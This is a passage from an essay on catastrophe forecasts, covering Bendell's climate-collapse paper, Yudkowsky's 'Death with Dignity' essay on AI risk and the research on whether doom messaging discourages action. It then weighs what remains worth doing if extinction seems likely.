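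Bendell thought collapse was inevitable, catastrophe probable and extinction possible. By collapse he meant an uneven ending of people's normal ways of getting food, shelter, security and meaning, which need not amount to civilisational collapse. He advised people to ask what they most want to keep, what they should let go of to avoid making matters worse, and what they could bring back from earlier ways of life. He still wrote that cutting emissions was more important than ever, because nobody can fully know where the point of no return is until it has passed.

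In VICE's *The Collapse of Civilization May Have Already Begun*, the climate scientist Michael Mann said there was no credible evidence that near-term collapse was inevitable. Gavin Schmidt of NASA thought that storms might cause local collapses but that the case for a global one was much harder to make. The writer Jeremy Lent complained that Bendell slipped between "inevitable" and "likely". Wolfgang Knorr of Lund University was more sympathetic, and thought the critics were concentrating on details and avoiding the larger danger. In his 2020 revision, Bendell acknowledged that the paper did not prove collapse was inevitable.

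Bendell's most specific forecast was that climate stress would disrupt the basic functioning of societies in less than ten years, causing starvation, disease and war, and that rich countries would not escape. That period ends in July 2028. So far, no rich country has suffered mass starvation or civil war because of the climate. He also repeated the oceanographer Peter Wadhams's prediction that the Arctic Ocean would be free of ice one summer "in the next few years". In September 2025 the ice still covered about 4.6 million square kilometres at its yearly minimum, far above the one million below which scientists usually call the Arctic ice-free.

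Bendell has since changed how he describes the collapse. He told VICE that his ten-year horizon was a guess. In Resilience's *I was wrong to conclude collapse is inevitable…* (2023), he denied having predicted that collapse would happen by 2028 and said it had already begun before he wrote the paper. In Resilience's *What do we value most?* (2026), he described a slow process that began around 2015 and that most people experience as a rising cost of living. He defines collapse as irreversible, but higher prices alone are not evidence of irreversible change, and he attributes some of the recent increases to wars he calls avoidable. His claim is now much harder to test, because a slow process can always take longer.

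Even if Bendell is right about collapse, it would not follow that all effort is futile. People who could no longer prevent collapse might still be able to feed one another, make nuclear power stations safe and prevent extinction.

### Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity"

Eliezer Yudkowsky was even more pessimistic about AI. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studied how to make advanced AI safe. On 1 April 2022 he published an essay titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". The title was a joke, but he seriously argued that people would not learn to control advanced AI in time and that their chance of survival was close to zero.

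Yudkowsky wanted people to keep working. Since they would find it hard to care about doubling a chance of survival that still rounded to zero, he suggested they aim to help humanity die with more dignity. He measured dignity by the base-2 logarithm of the odds of survival, *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of survival. Doubling the odds therefore always adds one point, however small they are.

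This may help people stay motivated, but it is a poor guide to how much they should spend. A project that raises the chance of survival from one in a million to two in a million earns about one point and saves 8,000 lives on average. Raising the chance from 50 to 67 per cent also earns about one point, but saves about 1.3 billion lives on average. Yudkowsky recognised that effort matters more when the chance is near 50 per cent. He had worked hardest when he thought the odds were about even, and by 2022 he was allowing himself to work a little less.

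Yudkowsky also warned against pretending that a favourite plan will work because everyone is doomed otherwise. People who reason this way tend to do it repeatedly. If a plan depends on five separate assumptions, each with a 20 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 1 in 3,000. He thought that if humanity survived, it would be because something went unexpectedly well and people were ready to make use of it. They would be readier if they had kept an accurate view of their situation and had not lied to one another. He opposed breaking ordinary moral rules in desperation because he expected such schemes to fail or do harm.

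In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish found the idea of dying with dignity demotivating and depressing. An "out" is a card that would let a losing player win. A player with only one out should play as if that card will come, because nothing else can save the game. The player can do this without believing the card is likely to come, so the advice is compatible with Yudkowsky's warning as long as people remember how unlikely their outs are.

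MIRI did not give up either, which shows that someone who thinks one approach will fail can still try another. In its 2024 strategy, published on the EA Forum, it expected to emphasize policy and public communication more than research.

### Does news of doom make people give up?

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay said that aiming for dignity amounted to giving up, while another said the essay had persuaded them to start working on the problem. Researchers have not tested how such essays affect people who work on AI, but they have run large experiments with messages about the climate.

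Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. One of them, which used frightening facts to arouse negative emotions, increased people's willingness to share climate information by about 12 percentage points. According to ACSH's *On Climate Change, We'd Rather Share Doom and Gloom Than Plant Trees*, even sceptics liked to share it.

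The experiment also measured effort. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, which analyses responses from 60 countries, describes an optional task in which people searched through numbers for particular combinations so that trees would be planted. None of the 11 methods increased the effort people made, and several reduced it. The researchers suspected that people did not want to spend the time. In a later American experiment, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (2026), no message increased donations to environmental causes. Other kinds of message, not just doom, can therefore fail to get people to give time or money.

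*Fear motivates and dread stalls* found that people in Britain who felt more fear supported climate policies more, while those who felt more dread supported them less. Neither feeling predicted how hard people worked on a similar task. The researchers measured emotions people already had, so they could not tell whether the emotions caused the difference in support.

*Psychological inoculation against climate doom* tested whether a warning about manipulation helps people recognise exaggerated headlines. The warning helped, and it did not make people more sceptical of ordinary climate news. People who found the doom headlines more manipulative also intended to do less for the environment. The researchers think such headlines may discourage action, but people who already intended to do little may simply have been quicker to call them manipulative.

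*I have no future* defines climate doomism as the belief that it is too late to act and that an apocalyptic breakdown is inevitable, and argues that the resulting despair undermines action. Researchers writing for Resilience say that frightening messages work well only when they also make people feel more able to do something. But the experiments mostly tested short messages about how bad climate change is, so they provide much less evidence about the effects of believing for years that nothing can prevent extinction.

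None of these studies can show whether a forecast is true. If a forecast is true, hiding it to keep people working could misdirect their effort. A speaker who believes the chance of survival is 2 per cent, and that effort could raise it to 4, can say both.

### What would still be worth doing

Even if people somehow knew that extinction was certain, they could still delay it. Doctors do not think it pointless to give a dying patient another good year. Delaying extinction by a year would give eight billion people another year each, which adds up to about 110 million lifetimes of 73 years.

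People could also relieve suffering. Painkillers would still work, and food would still help a hungry child, even if humanity had no future. In his 2026 list of questions, Bendell asks what people could make peace with, and with whom, to lessen suffering. People could also protect the animals that would outlive them, for example by shutting down dangerous factories while somebody still knew how.

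Other activities would lose much of their point. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what people value depends on the assumption that others will live after them. If everyone were going to die in thirty years, a scientist might see little reason to begin research that would take fifty years to cure a disease. Her work would be futile as a way of curing patients, though she might still enjoy it or want to understand the disease.

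People may also have reasons to resist that do not depend on success. Members of the resistance in Greaves's Secret Lock-in might refuse to serve the dictatorship because they do not want to take part in its crimes, even after learning that it will never fall. That would be a good reason to refuse, but a much weaker reason to launch an uprising that would fail and get thousands of people killed.

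When people are unsure whether they are doomed, relieving suffering and trying to survive may compete for the same money. The woman who is 99 per cent sure that all is lost could spend her 100 billion dollars on relieving pain, which would almost certainly do some good, or on one chance in 2,000 of saving everyone. Doctors often avoid this choice by treating a patient's pain while they keep looking for a cure, and a society with enough people and money left could also do both.
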